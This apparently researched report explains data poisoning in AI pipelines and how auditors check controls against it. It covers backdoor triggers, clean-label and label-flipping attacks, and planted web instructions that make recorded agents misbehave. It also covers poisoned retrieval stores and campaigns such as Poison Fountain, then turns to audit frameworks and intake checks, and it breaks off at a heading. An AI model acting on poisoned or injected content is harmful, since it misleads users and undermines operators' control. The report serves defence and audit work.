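# Data poisoning in AI training and orchestration pipelines: the controls that prevent and detect it, and how auditors check them

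## What data poisoning is and where it enters an AI pipeline

Data poisoning is deliberately adding, changing or removing data so that an AI system that learns from the data, or uses it while running, behaves as an attacker wants. It works because a modern AI model learns from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. A training program adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the model reproduces the patterns in a large body of examples. Anyone who controls some of those examples can therefore influence the patterns the model learns. For this reason, *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to protect data at every stage of a system's life.

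The examples reach the model through a pipeline, the sequence of steps that collects, stores, cleans and delivers data. An attacker needs access to only one of those steps and may need to change very little there. Anand (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a large language model, the kind of text model behind chatbots.

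### Drift, honest errors, prompt injection and altered weights

Models can also fail in ways that look like poisoning when no one has attacked them. One cause is drift, a change in the statistical properties of data over time. For example, a bank might train a fraud detector on last year's card payments. If customers then start paying in a new way, the detector may flag honest purchases. NSA and its partners treat drift and maliciously modified data as separate risks. Their table of the AI system lifecycle lists malicious modification as a risk from data collection onwards, but drift only once the system is in use.

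Honest mistakes also fall outside the definition. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning*, an article for software developers, excludes ordinary noise and accidental mislabelling. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a chapter of the software-security foundation's guide to AI, treats accidental falsehoods in training data as a real problem but outside the scope of security.

Poisoning is hard to distinguish from honest error in practice, because a record doesn't show intent. A tumour scan with the wrong label looks the same whether a tired radiologist or a bribed one labelled it. A control has to catch the bad record before anyone can work out whether it was deliberate. Ordinary data quality checks therefore have some value against attackers, but they are not enough, because an attacker, unlike someone making an honest mistake, can choose changes that will pass them.

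Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads while it is running, and the model follows them. A web page might contain a hidden line telling an AI assistant to forward its user's email. This does not change the model's training, and the attack ends when the assistant stops reading the page. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists prompt injection and poisoning as separate classes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. But prompt injection can also lead to poisoned training data. Some developers train agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) on recordings of other agents working on live websites. An instruction planted on one of those sites can make the recorded agent misbehave, and the recording then carries the misbehaviour into training.

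Finally, an attacker can alter a model's weights directly, without touching the data. NIST calls this model poisoning. It is most common in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model and send their updates to a central server, and in supply chains, where a supplier delivers a tampered-with model. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study of attacks on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) name poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two routes to the same harms, including running the attacker's code on a victim's machine.

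The difference matters to defenders because a check that a dataset has not changed gives no assurance about a file of weights. But the categories overlap when a company buys a model that its supplier trained on poisoned data. The supplier suffered data poisoning, while the buyer receives bad weights and never sees the dataset. OWASP includes this case in its list of ways to poison data, and has a separate heading, supply-chain model poisoning, for supplied models that an attacker has manipulated.

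### Whether a corrupted retrieval store counts

The larger disagreement is about data that a model never trains on. Many systems keep a collection of documents, called a retrieval store. When a user asks a question, software searches the store and adds relevant passages to the model's input. An agent may also keep a memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions that it reads later. A false document in the store or a false note in the memory can change the system's behavior within seconds.

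NIST defines data poisoning as an attack during training in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that handle images and sound as well as text, defines it just as narrowly, as an attacker with access to the training set putting malicious samples into it. OWASP's wider definition also covers data for "in-context learning", meaning whatever the system adds to a model's input to inform its answer. Tampering with that data is not data poisoning under NIST's definition.

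OWASP argues for the wider reading because documents added to a prompt serve the same purpose as training data, which is to control the model's behaviour. Organisations often add documents because training or retraining a model would cost too much. OWASP concludes that these documents need the same protection as training data.

The narrow reading also has merit. Poison that a model has learned stays in the weights after an engineer deletes the offending record, so recovery may require retraining. Deleting a false document from a retrieval store usually stops the harm if no copy survives in a cache or an agent's memory. The two kinds of poisoning also need different detectors, and a success rate measured on one is weak evidence about the other. Agent memory fits the term least well, since the attacker may never touch the stored data and may only need to tell the agent something that it then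 records itself.

On balance, the wide definition is better for deciding what to protect. An organisation that uses the narrow one can pass every check on its training data and still leave its document store open to anyone with an account. The distinction still matters when reading evidence, because results about poisoned training sets should not be assumed to apply to other data.

### What attackers want and what they change

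The crudest aim is to make the system perform badly for everybody, as when a competitor fills a product classifier's training set with junk data. NIST classifies this as an availability attack, and OWASP calls it sabotage. It is comparatively easy to notice because the failures appear on ordinary inputs.

A targeted error is narrower. The attacker wants the model to get one or a few cases wrong, for example to let one company's invoices through a fraud check, and to behave normally otherwise, so average accuracy barely changes. NIST also describes a version aimed at a subpopulation, such as every customer with a certain combination of features.

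A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In one of OWASP's examples, a fraud detector passes any transaction for one specific amount. NIST traces the idea to a 2017 attack called BadNets, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the false label and misread any image that carried it. Unlike in other poisoning, the attacker must not only corrupt the training data but also get the trigger in front of the finished model later.

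OWASP and NIST also use these terms differently. OWASP gives "backdoor" and "Trojan attack" as other names for targeted poisoning, while NIST treats targeted and backdoor poisoning as separate categories. The difference matters when reading a test report. A search for triggers could find nothing in a model that always misjudges one company's invoices, because that error needs no trigger.

OWASP's longest example shows how much the choice of target affects detection. An attacker breaks into the training database of an autonomous missile's camera system and adds pictures of houses labelled "fighter planes". A decent set of test images would include houses and expose the fault. So the attacker uses only pictures of houses with white crosses on their doors, which no tester thought to include, and then paints crosses on the houses the missile is meant to hit.

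The simplest change to the data itself is a flipped label. InfoQ's example is a pet classifier whose training set has some cats labeled as dogs and some dogs labeled as cats. The pictures are genuine and only the labels are wrong, so a person who compares a picture with its label can see the mistake.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters a record slightly but leaves its correct label in place, so there is no false label to detect. For example, a photograph labelled "dog" still looks like a dog, but small changes to its pixels make the model's internal representation of it resemble that of one particular photograph of a bird. After training, the model classifies that bird as a dog. According to NIST, clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples than attacks with false labels, but the attacker doesn't need to control the labelling.

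Language models learn mostly from unlabeled text, which attackers usually poison by inserting documents, such as a web page with a false claim or a code file with a deliberate bug. Removing documents is just as possible but gets less attention. If an attacker removes every complaint about a faulty product from a dataset, a model trained on the rest will describe the product too favorably, even though no remaining record is false.

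Each of these forms can serve more than one aim. Flipped labels can ruin a classifier's overall accuracy, cause one specific error, or, when combined with a trigger, install a backdoor.

### One record on its way through a pipeline

A customer reviewing a child's car seat on a shopping site might write, "The buckle jammed after a month." A company might use that review to train a model and later to answer shoppers' questions. Many people would handle the review along the way.

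| Stage | What happens to the review | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A crawler copies the page, or a data supplier sells a copy | The reviewer, people with fake accounts, the site's owner, the supplier, an intruder on the connection |
| Labelling | A worker marks it as praise or complaint | The worker, the labelling firm, anyone with a login to the labelling tool |
| Storage | It sits in a database with millions of others | Data engineers, administrators, an intruder with stolen credentials |
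| Cleaning | Scripts strip the formatting, drop duplicates and filter out junk | Authors of the scripts, maintainers of the software libraries that the scripts use |
| Pretraining | A model learns general patterns of language from a huge body of text, the review included | Staff who choose the sources and set how often each one repeats |
| Fine-tuning | Developers turn it into a sample question and answer, and train the model further on a small set of these | The writers of the samples, outside vendors, publishers of free datasets |
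| Learning from feedback | Users rate the system's answers about the seat, and the ratings steer more training | Any user, above all one with many accounts; paid raters |
| Retrieval | Software fetches the review when a shopper asks about the seat | The reviewer again, anyone who can edit the store, outsiders whose text the store takes in automatically |

Outsiders can poison data most easily at the two ends of the pipeline, where the system accepts contributions from the public. An attacker can write a review, rate an answer or edit a public page without breaking in or stealing a password. In OWASP's example, a seller creates fake accounts to post praise for a product, which pushes it up in the recommendations. In split-view poisoning, a page that was harmless when somebody chose it for a dataset changes before the trainer downloads it.

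In the middle of the pipeline, the danger comes from insiders and intruders. NSA and its partners say the organisation that acquires the data must guard against both from the moment of ingestion. InfoQ describes medical datasets in which people with ordinary access contribute scans of cancerous tumours labelled as benign, which go unnoticed for long periods.

Cleaning deserves more suspicion than it tends to get. Its purpose is to alter and delete records, so a changed file at this stage is not in itself a sign of tampering. One extra filter rule that drops any text containing the word "buckle" would remove the car-seat complaint and every other complaint like it. The rule would look routine, so an auditor would have to read it, or compare the data before and after cleaning, to see the problem.

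Many organisations don't run the first five stages themselves. They fine-tune a model that another company has pretrained, and they inherit the effects of any poisoning in those earlier stages. NSA and its partners warn that inaccurate material can compromise both the model trained on it and any later model built on that one. Fine-tuning adds its own risk because the dataset is small, perhaps a few thousand examples, so each poisoned example makes up a far larger share of the training data than it would in pretraining.

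OWASP points out that an organisation can isolate its training environment from the earlier stages where people prepare data. It can then test inside that environment for poison that entered at the supplier or during preparation, and the person who planted the poison has no access to the tests. This protection fails if user feedback goes straight back into training. NSA and its partners therefore want developers to revalidate the model each time they add user feedback, and to secure that feedback as carefully as the original training data.

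### Two meanings of orchestration

A person or, more often, a program has to start all these steps in the right order. Engineers call such a program an orchestration platform, but they also use the term for a rather different kind of product.

In the older sense, orchestration means scheduling tasks, and Apache Airflow and Argo Workflows are two widely used open-source platforms for it. An engineer defines the tasks and their dependencies. For example, a workflow might fetch new reviews at two in the morning, clean them once the download finishes, and retrain the model if the cleaning succeeds. The platform starts each task, retries the ones that fail, and keeps a log. To do this, it needs credentials for the databases and the training machines. A person who can edit a workflow may therefore be able to point a training job at a different dataset, or delete the data validation step, without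 opening any of the records.

In the newer sense, an orchestration platform links models with data sources and tools while a system is answering. Developers often write these workflows with LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models. When a shopper asks a question, for example, the workflow searches the retrieval store, adds the passages it finds to the prompt and calls the model. It may then call a tool, such as a stock database, and save a note to memory. Each of these connections carries outside text to the model.

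The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026), the industry body's instructions for auditors of these platforms, use "orchestration" in both senses. They define an orchestrated service provider in the newer sense, as a company whose platforms and orchestration layers integrate and govern models inside other organisations. But their deployment guidance uses the older sense, giving Airflow and Argo Workflows as examples of orchestrators. Auditors therefore need to prepare for both kinds.

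In a scheduled training pipeline, a bad record has no effect until the next training run, which may leave days or months for a check to find it. In a run-time workflow, a planted document can cause a wrong answer as soon as the next query. Poison can also pass between them. For example, when a company logs its run-time conversations and a scheduled job later trains on the logs, a document that misled the system once can end up affecting the model's weights.

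### Who has tried it, and with what effect

NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in practice because it requires some control over training, but it lists documented cases. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Users fed it abuse, it began to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Someone also submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspected malware, to make it misclassify that family.

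The evidence that poisoning worked is stronger for Tay than for Gmail. Tay's behaviour changed in public, and nobody disputes it. NIST describes the Gmail campaign as an attempt, and the size of the campaign doesn't show how much it affected the filter. The targets kept learning from new data after release, and the attackers relied on this. In the car-seat example, this learning happens at the feedback stage.

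InfoQ also describes an attack on Google's image search, in which an antisemitic group uploaded pictures of portable ovens with false descriptions, so that people who searched for a type of baby stroller found the ovens instead. A search engine can index a picture under a false description without any model learning anything, so the case counts as data poisoning only under the wide definition.

The campaigns of 2026 have been more open about their purpose. Poison Fountain started in early January. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that it asks website owners to place hidden links on their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty code. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage" on it. One of them told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members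 work for major US AI companies. Landymore could not say how many sites would join, or whether AI companies would filter the material out. Poison Fountain has no demonstrated effect on any model.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement whose members hope to make future models less useful by feeding them bad material. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one Reddit group, which began in January, had 46,000 followers by August. Posts about the supposed death of President Trump from rabies on 7 June caused the AI summary in the DuckDuckGo search engine to state falsely that he had died, until it was corrected. Benchmark.pl's *AI dało się nabrać. Fake z Reddita "uśmiercił" Trumpa* (2026), a Polish report from early July, also traces the false summary to a Reddit discussion.

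Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts clearly satirical and unlikely to mislead anyone. That is a fair judgement about human readers, since one post describes the vice president dying at the age of 205. But a program that collects text for a search summary may fail to recognize the satire, and a moderation rule written for people does not protect it.

Some companies do much the same thing for commercial reasons. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence what AI systems tell people about such products. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the poison groups do roughly what brands call AI engine optimisation, and that whether to call it poisoning depends on one's point of view. The name makes little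 difference to the owner of the pipeline, because in both cases outsiders have written text to steer the system.

In the quickest demonstration, a technology journalist spent 20 minutes on an article ranking tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and published it on a personal website. The ranking was invented and put the journalist first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. The timing suggests that they found the article through web search, although Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presents the episode as a case of poisoned training data. Training and releasing a large model normally takes far longer than a day, while a chatbot that searches the web can pick up a new page almost at once. The DuckDuckGo summary probably went wrong in the same way, since it condenses search results.

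The effects visible in 2026 are therefore effects on live answers. None of these reports documents a public campaign changing the weights of a production language model, but this is only limited reassurance. Although crude sabotage would probably have been noticed, a competent backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and a company that found one in its own model would have little reason to announce it.

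## What audit frameworks and laws require

Customers and regulators usually can't inspect a company's pipeline, so they often depend on an auditor to tell them whether its defences against poisoning are adequate. The auditor needs criteria, which are written requirements to compare with the evidence. An auditor can check, and possibly disprove, a specific claim such as "Only these six engineers can change the training set, and the log shows no changes by anyone else", but not an opinion such as "The company protects its data well".

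Most criteria for data poisoning controls come from voluntary standards and official advice rather than law, although a customer can make any of them compulsory by contract. They set out the same broad duties, such as knowing where data came from and controlling who can change it, but don't specify how much poisoned data a control has to catch.

### The AI Controls Matrix and its control on poisoning

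The Cloud Security Alliance released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. It has 247 control objectives, four more than the 2025 original, in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). For Level 1 of the alliance's STAR for AI programme, a company answers 320 questions about itself and submits the answers to the alliance's registry. For Level 2, an outside auditor certifies the company. A buyer should find out which level a supplier holds, because Level 1 relies on the supplier's own answers.

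The Cloud Security Alliance gives each control a short specification that states the requirement, implementation guidelines for the people who build the control, and auditing guidelines for the people who check it. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) offer "guidance and recommendations", so in principle a company can meet the specification another way if it can show that its method works.

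DSP-21, "Data Poisoning Prevention & Detection", requires an organisation to define, implement and evaluate measures that prevent data poisoning in AI models, and to detect poisoning continuously. "Evaluate" is the most useful word for an auditor. A filter that runs every night does not meet the requirement if nobody has ever tested it. A yearly scan of the dataset also falls short, because it is not continuous.

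The alliance's implementation guidelines for every kind of organisation start with governance. The alliance recommends defining what makes data "fit for purpose", vetting sources, tracking provenance (the record of where data came from and what was done to it), and checking digital signatures on datasets, models and software. For monitoring, it recommends periodic audits of datasets, baseline measurements, and alerts to the data's owner when the statistics pass a set threshold. It also recommends integrity checks, logs of who submitted or changed data, prompt reports of odd model behaviour, and reviews of the model's output against what the business expected.

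None of these items includes a number. One company might set its alert to go off when 1% of a dataset's records change character in a week, and another might choose 10%. Both would have the thresholds and alerts that the alliance recommends, but neither would notice poisoning on the scale that Anand reports, since 300 files are only 0.03% of a dataset of a million. The auditor therefore has to examine how the company chose its threshold as well as whether it has one.

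The Cloud Security Alliance's implementation and auditing guidelines for DSP-21 also don't match. The ten checks it gives auditors of orchestration platforms cover sanitisation, encryption, incident response plans and staff training, none of which is in the implementation list. A platform that built exactly what that list recommends could still fail some of the checks, so a company preparing for an audit would benefit from reading both documents.

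The specification refers to poisoning "in AI models", which could mean only the data a model trains on. The Cloud Security Alliance's instructions to auditors suggest a wider reading. For application providers, they include user inputs and content repositories among the sources to validate, and a retrieval store is a content repository. Because the specification is ambiguous, an auditor and a client would do well to agree in writing on which reading applies before the audit starts.

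### The neighbouring controls on provenance and integrity

DSP-20 is one of two other controls that DSP-21 relies on. It requires documenting and tracing data sources, and making information about them available where law or regulation demands it. Its guidelines recommend keeping logs that nobody can alter, versions of each dataset, and a record of every transformation, such as filling in missing values. They also recommend that different people manage, use and audit the provenance records. Otherwise, an engineer who slipped in a bad file could also write its provenance record.

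Provenance makes a poisoned record easier to trace, but it doesn't show whether the record is true. In the car-seat example, a perfect provenance record would show that a named account posted the review on a certain day and that a crawler copied it an hour later, but a competitor could still have invented the review. The alliance also advises organisations to dispose securely of provenance records they no longer need, in line with their data lifecycle policies. This may make poisoning harder to trace, because a backdoor can stay hidden for years and the records may be gone by the time someone finds it. A sensible rule would be to keep the records for at least as long as any model trained on the data is in use.

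DSP-23, which covers integrity, requires an organisation to check regularly that its data for training, fine-tuning or "augmentation" is consistent and in the expected form, to keep versions of its datasets, and to restrict who can change them. The guidelines list measurements such as the duplication rate and the distribution of labels. They also recommend approving every change to a dataset and logging who approved it and why.

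DSP-23's most valuable recommendation for an investigation is to link each dataset version to the model version trained on it and the training settings used. If a company discovers in May that a January batch was bad, these links show which models were trained on it. Without them, the company may have to treat every model trained since January as suspect.

"Augmentation" here could mean either making extra training examples by cropping or flipping existing images, or adding retrieved documents to a prompt. If it means the second, DSP-23 directly covers the retrieval store.

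### How the matrix divides the work

The alliance writes for four roles besides the orchestrated service provider. A model provider trains the model, an application provider builds the product people use, an AI customer buys it, and a cloud service provider supplies the computing.

Under DSP-21, the Cloud Security Alliance makes no recommendations specifically for model providers. Only the shared recommendations apply to them, and one of these is to report strange model behaviour to the model provider, which would mean reporting it to themselves. This gap is odd because model providers control most of the training data and their choices affect everyone who builds on the model.

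The Cloud Security Alliance gives orchestrated service providers and application providers the same four items. The only one that adds much to the shared list is that providers should check data at its source, before submitting it to the AI system, for outliers and suspicious changes in its distribution. The other three repeat the shared items on logging, reporting and output reviews.

Customers have the lightest responsibilities. In addition to the shared list, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommend that they report unusual behaviour, compare outputs with expected business results, and watch for illogical outputs. This is reasonable for a company that rents a chatbot and never sees the training data. But the shared list is addressed to "All Actors", so, read literally, it also recommends that the same company monitor the statistics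 of training data in real time. An auditor would have to accept that some shared items don't apply, and should ask for the reasons in writing.

If the car-seat review is false and reaches shoppers through a retrieval store, the platform and the application provider should both have validated it at source. The guidelines do not specify which of them goes first or what happens if each relies on the other, so their contract needs to name the one responsible for the check.

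The recommendations differ more by role under DSP-23. The alliance recommends that application providers run anomaly detection on their datasets and keep every dataset in their training pipelines under version control. It recommends neither for orchestrated service providers, but it gives them a wider recommendation on approvals, which should cover data updates "across all integrated systems". Customers should keep a version history of their own specialist datasets, have legal or compliance staff sign off changes, and check integrity before and after an upload.

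### The agencies' guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security* is an information sheet from six security bodies, including NSA and the FBI. It is not legally binding, and organisations cannot be certified against it. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, owners of US national security systems, federal civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers three risks (the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift) and recommends ten general practices, from tracking provenance to regular risk assessments.

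The agencies want developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on, to make every effort to filter out malicious and inaccurate data. But they describe such filtering as an area of active research, "particularly at web-scale", and for now call it "a best-effort endeavor". They consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods.

Given that admission, an auditor can't fairly fault a developer for failing to prove that a dataset of billions of web pages contains no poison, because nobody can prove that. The agencies suggest that, ideally, dataset curators and model developers should attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. The buyer should review those claims before accepting the model. An auditor can ask for the test results and ask the buyer to show that someone read them.

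The agencies also recommend that buyers strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their systems are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier that never searched for poisoned data can sign it honestly. The certificate is therefore useful only if it comes with a description of the search.

The agencies don't recommend that organisations use web-crawled data if they lack the resources to check it properly, until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. These texts rarely give such a clear reason not to go ahead, and following this advice would rule out training directly on crawled pages for many small firms.

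### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mentions data poisoning by name, and its relevant articles apply to high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review lists systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these. High-risk systems also include AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

Article 10 requires a provider that trains a model for a high-risk system to govern its training, validation and testing datasets. The provider's practices must cover the data's origin, preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, and any gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. Article 10 doesn't mention attackers. This hardly matters for false labels, because a wrong label is an error whether or not it was deliberate.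 Clean-label poisoning is harder to bring under Article 10 because it leaves no obvious error in the record.

Article 15(5) of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attempts to manipulate the training dataset (data poisoning) or pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). This goes further than the DSP-21 specification, which requires prevention and detection but does not cover what an organisation does after detection.

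The Act therefore uses "data poisoning" in the narrow sense. A false document in a retrieval store would have to come under the general duty of resilience, which uses the word "unauthorised". Someone who breaks into the store is plainly unauthorised, but a provider could argue that the duty does not cover someone who posts a false review through an ordinary account on a public site, because that person has permission to post. The better reading is probably that permission to post a review does not include permission to change an AI system's output, but the text leaves room for dispute.

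Articles 10 and 15(5) bind providers, meaning those who develop a high-risk system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers, the organisations that use such a system, have a smaller duty under Article 26 to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. An orchestration company that doesn't itself provide a high-risk system isn't directly subject to Article 10 or 15(5). But under Article 25, a company that supplies tools or components for one must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Act exempts most free and open-source components from this requirement. An auditor will therefore often find a platform's obligations on poisoning in its contracts.

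None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were originally due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force from 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For high-risk AI inside products under EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028.

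Other parts of the Act already apply, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data, though the purpose is to detect bias. An auditor who uses Articles 10 and 15(5) as criteria before December 2027 is measuring readiness and should not report a shortfall as a breach of the law.

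Even once the duties apply, outside auditors won't check every system, because the Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own conformity. These providers must keep technical documentation that describes where the training data came from, how it was labelled and cleaned, and what security measures are in place. The documentation must also include signed and dated test reports. A regulator can demand it later, so it is the natural place for an auditor to begin.

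### ISO, HITRUST, NIST and OWASP

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Its annex includes controls on data acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation, and its guidance names data poisoning as an example of a security threat specific to AI. An accredited body can certify a company that has left out some controls, as long as the company justifies the omissions in a document called the statement of applicability. A certificate is therefore weak evidence about poisoning until the auditor has read that statement and confirmed that it includes the data controls.

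HITRUST, an American organisation whose security certificates are common in health care, offers an AI security certification on top of its general ones. The AI requirements address data poisoning, among other threats. An outside assessor tests a company's evidence, and HITRUST reviews the results before it issues a certificate.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists data poisoning as a common security concern and recommends that organisations evaluate and document the security and resilience of their systems. Its companion profile for generative AI suggests red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to assess resilience to poisoning and other attacks. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a pass mark. Bregkou classes them as risk frameworks rather than catalogues of controls. They are more useful for checking whether a company has considered poisoning than for deciding whether a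 particular filter is adequate.

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models includes "Data and Model Poisoning" as LLM04. The entry recommends tracking where data comes from, vetting suppliers and keeping datasets under version control, among other measures. As with the NIST texts, companies can't be certified against it, but auditors can use such lists to find omissions in a company's risk assessment. FINOS's *CCC.GenAI.TH02*, a threat entry from a financial-industry software foundation, links data poisoning to the OWASP item and to two entries in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. One ATLAS entry covers poisoned training data and the other covers poisoned retrieval, so a risk register that lists only the first has probably missed the retrieval store.

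Companies would like one audit to count for several of these texts. The alliance has compared its matrix with the others, and Bregkou reports that, of the matrix's 247 controls, 5 have no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, 85 have none in the EU AI Act and 110 have none in the NIST frameworks. These figures count only what the matrix has and the other text lacks, so they do not show how much of the AI Act a company satisfies by meeting the matrix. A gap is also not always a defect in the other text. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, lacks 104 of the controls, but 97 of those concern matters such as physical security and staffing that it deliberately leaves to other standards.

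| Instrument | Binding or voluntary | Who must act | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance: DSP-20, DSP-21 and DSP-23 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Model, orchestration, application and cloud providers, and customers | Questionnaire answers at Level 1; records and controls that an outside auditor examines at Level 2 |
| NSA and partners: *AI Data Security* | Voluntary advice | Mainly organisations that use AI; also dataset curators and model developers | Attestations from suppliers, ideally with test results for their filters |
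| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15(5) | Binding, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation on data and security, with signed test reports |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with a certificate | Any organisation that adopts it | Statement of applicability, and records that the chosen controls operate |
| HITRUST AI security certification | Voluntary, with a certificate | Organisations that seek it | Evidence that an outside assessor has tested |
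| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | Voluntary | Any organisation that adopts them | Documented risk assessments and security evaluations |
| OWASP LLM04:2025 | Voluntary advice | Developers of language-model applications | None prescribed |

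## Validating data sources before ingestion

Under DSP-21, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends that companies vet their data sources and validate signatures before use, but it leaves the procedure to them. A company can do most of this work in an intake check, which it runs on each outside dataset before its pipeline can read the files. Security agencies from eight countries give advice on such checks in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a guide to supply chain risks that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) co-published. NCSC-NZ considers prevention often more effective than detection for data risks. Prevention also takes less work, because a company can reject a suspicious file with an email to the supplier but may have to train a new model if it finds the file after training.

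An intake check has to establish whether the files are the ones the supplier approved and whether that approval can be trusted. Hashes and digital signatures answer the first question almost completely, but they can't help with the second, because a signature on a poisoned file is still valid if the supplier signed it. NCSC-NZ also warns that these methods verify data against its source and don't detect anything that happened before publication.

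### From register entry to release

Validation starts with a register that names an owner inside the company for each data source, so that somebody is responsible for acting when a supplier announces a breach. Much of this information may already exist, because the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance for DSP-19, a control on data location, recommends listing all data assets with their owners, sensitivity, origin and processing methods.

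The owner then assesses how far to trust the source, considering the supplier's reputation and, more usefully, who could have written or changed the content before it arrived. A shopping site with excellent security still publishes reviews by strangers, so the register should describe the contributors as well as the publisher.

Next, the owner chooses a dated release that will not change and records it in the register, because the later steps compare the files with it. Many publishers offer a link to the "latest" copy, but the data at that link may change within a week.

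A program downloads the files to an isolated machine and computes a hash of each one. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is a string of 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file changes the string completely. The program compares each hash with the supplier's published list of hashes. *MagBridge-Battery* (2026), a research dataset for diagnosing lithium-ion batteries, comes with a hash list covering every file. A supplier's list should reach the company by a different route from the data, since an intruder who can replace a file on the supplier's server can probably replace a list in the same folder.

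A signature on the list reduces that problem. The supplier signs the list with a private key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. One signature covers the whole delivery because the list contains the hash of every file. The recipient still has to get the public key from a source it trusts, such as the contract or a certificate authority, and anyone who steals the private key can forge the supplier's signature.

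The files then stay in quarantine on the isolated machine while automated tests check them for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. The 2026 revision added this advice, according to the change notes for the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the Australian edition of the same guidance. Quarantine also gives a supplier time to discover a break-in, perhaps a week after delivery, before the files are used for training.

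Finally, someone other than the person who wanted the data decides whether to accept it and records the reasons. The pipeline gets access only after that. NSA and its partners recommend that the recipient sign the dataset at this point, which gives the controls inside the pipeline a fixed version to check against.

The register entry below is for an invented delivery of product reviews.

| Field | Entry |
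|---|---|
| Source | Reviews of child car seats, from an outside data supplier |
| Owner | Purchasing lead, product data |
| Contributors | Members of the public with accounts on four shopping sites |
| Trust rating | Medium: reliable supplier for three years, but anyone can post a review |
| Version | Release of 1 November 2026, three files |
| Signature on hash list | Valid; supplier confirmed the key by phone |
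| Hash check | Files 1 and 3 match; file 2 does not |
| Quarantine tests | Files 1 and 3 passed; file 2 not tested |
| Decision | Files 1 and 3 accepted, file 2 rejected; data security manager, 9 November |
| Permitted use | Fine-tuning only |

The supplier's list gives file 2 a hash beginning 7c1e09, but the downloaded file's hash begins b84f52. To help find the cause, the owner can download the file again. If the second copy matches, the first was probably damaged during the download. If the second copy doesn't match either, the supplier may have corrected the file without updating the list, or someone may have tampered with it. In either case, the supplier should explain the difference and issue a new signed list. The owner should never edit the expected hash to fit the file, even when a training run is waiting.

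A hash check can pass an obviously wrong file, because the file will match if the publisher computed the hash from it. In July 2025 a compressed copy of Wikidata, the database behind many Wikipedia fact boxes, was about 4.9 GB instead of the usual 90, according to a bug report in Wikimedia Phabricator, *Incomplete Wikidata latest-all.json.bz2 dump (July 2025)* (2025). In September a download of English Wikipedia grew from about 25 GB to about 75, and a commenter on Wikimedia Phabricator guessed that 99% of users weren't noticing. People treated both as bugs. A rule that holds any delivery far from its usual size would have stopped both files.

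### Split-view poisoning and published hashes

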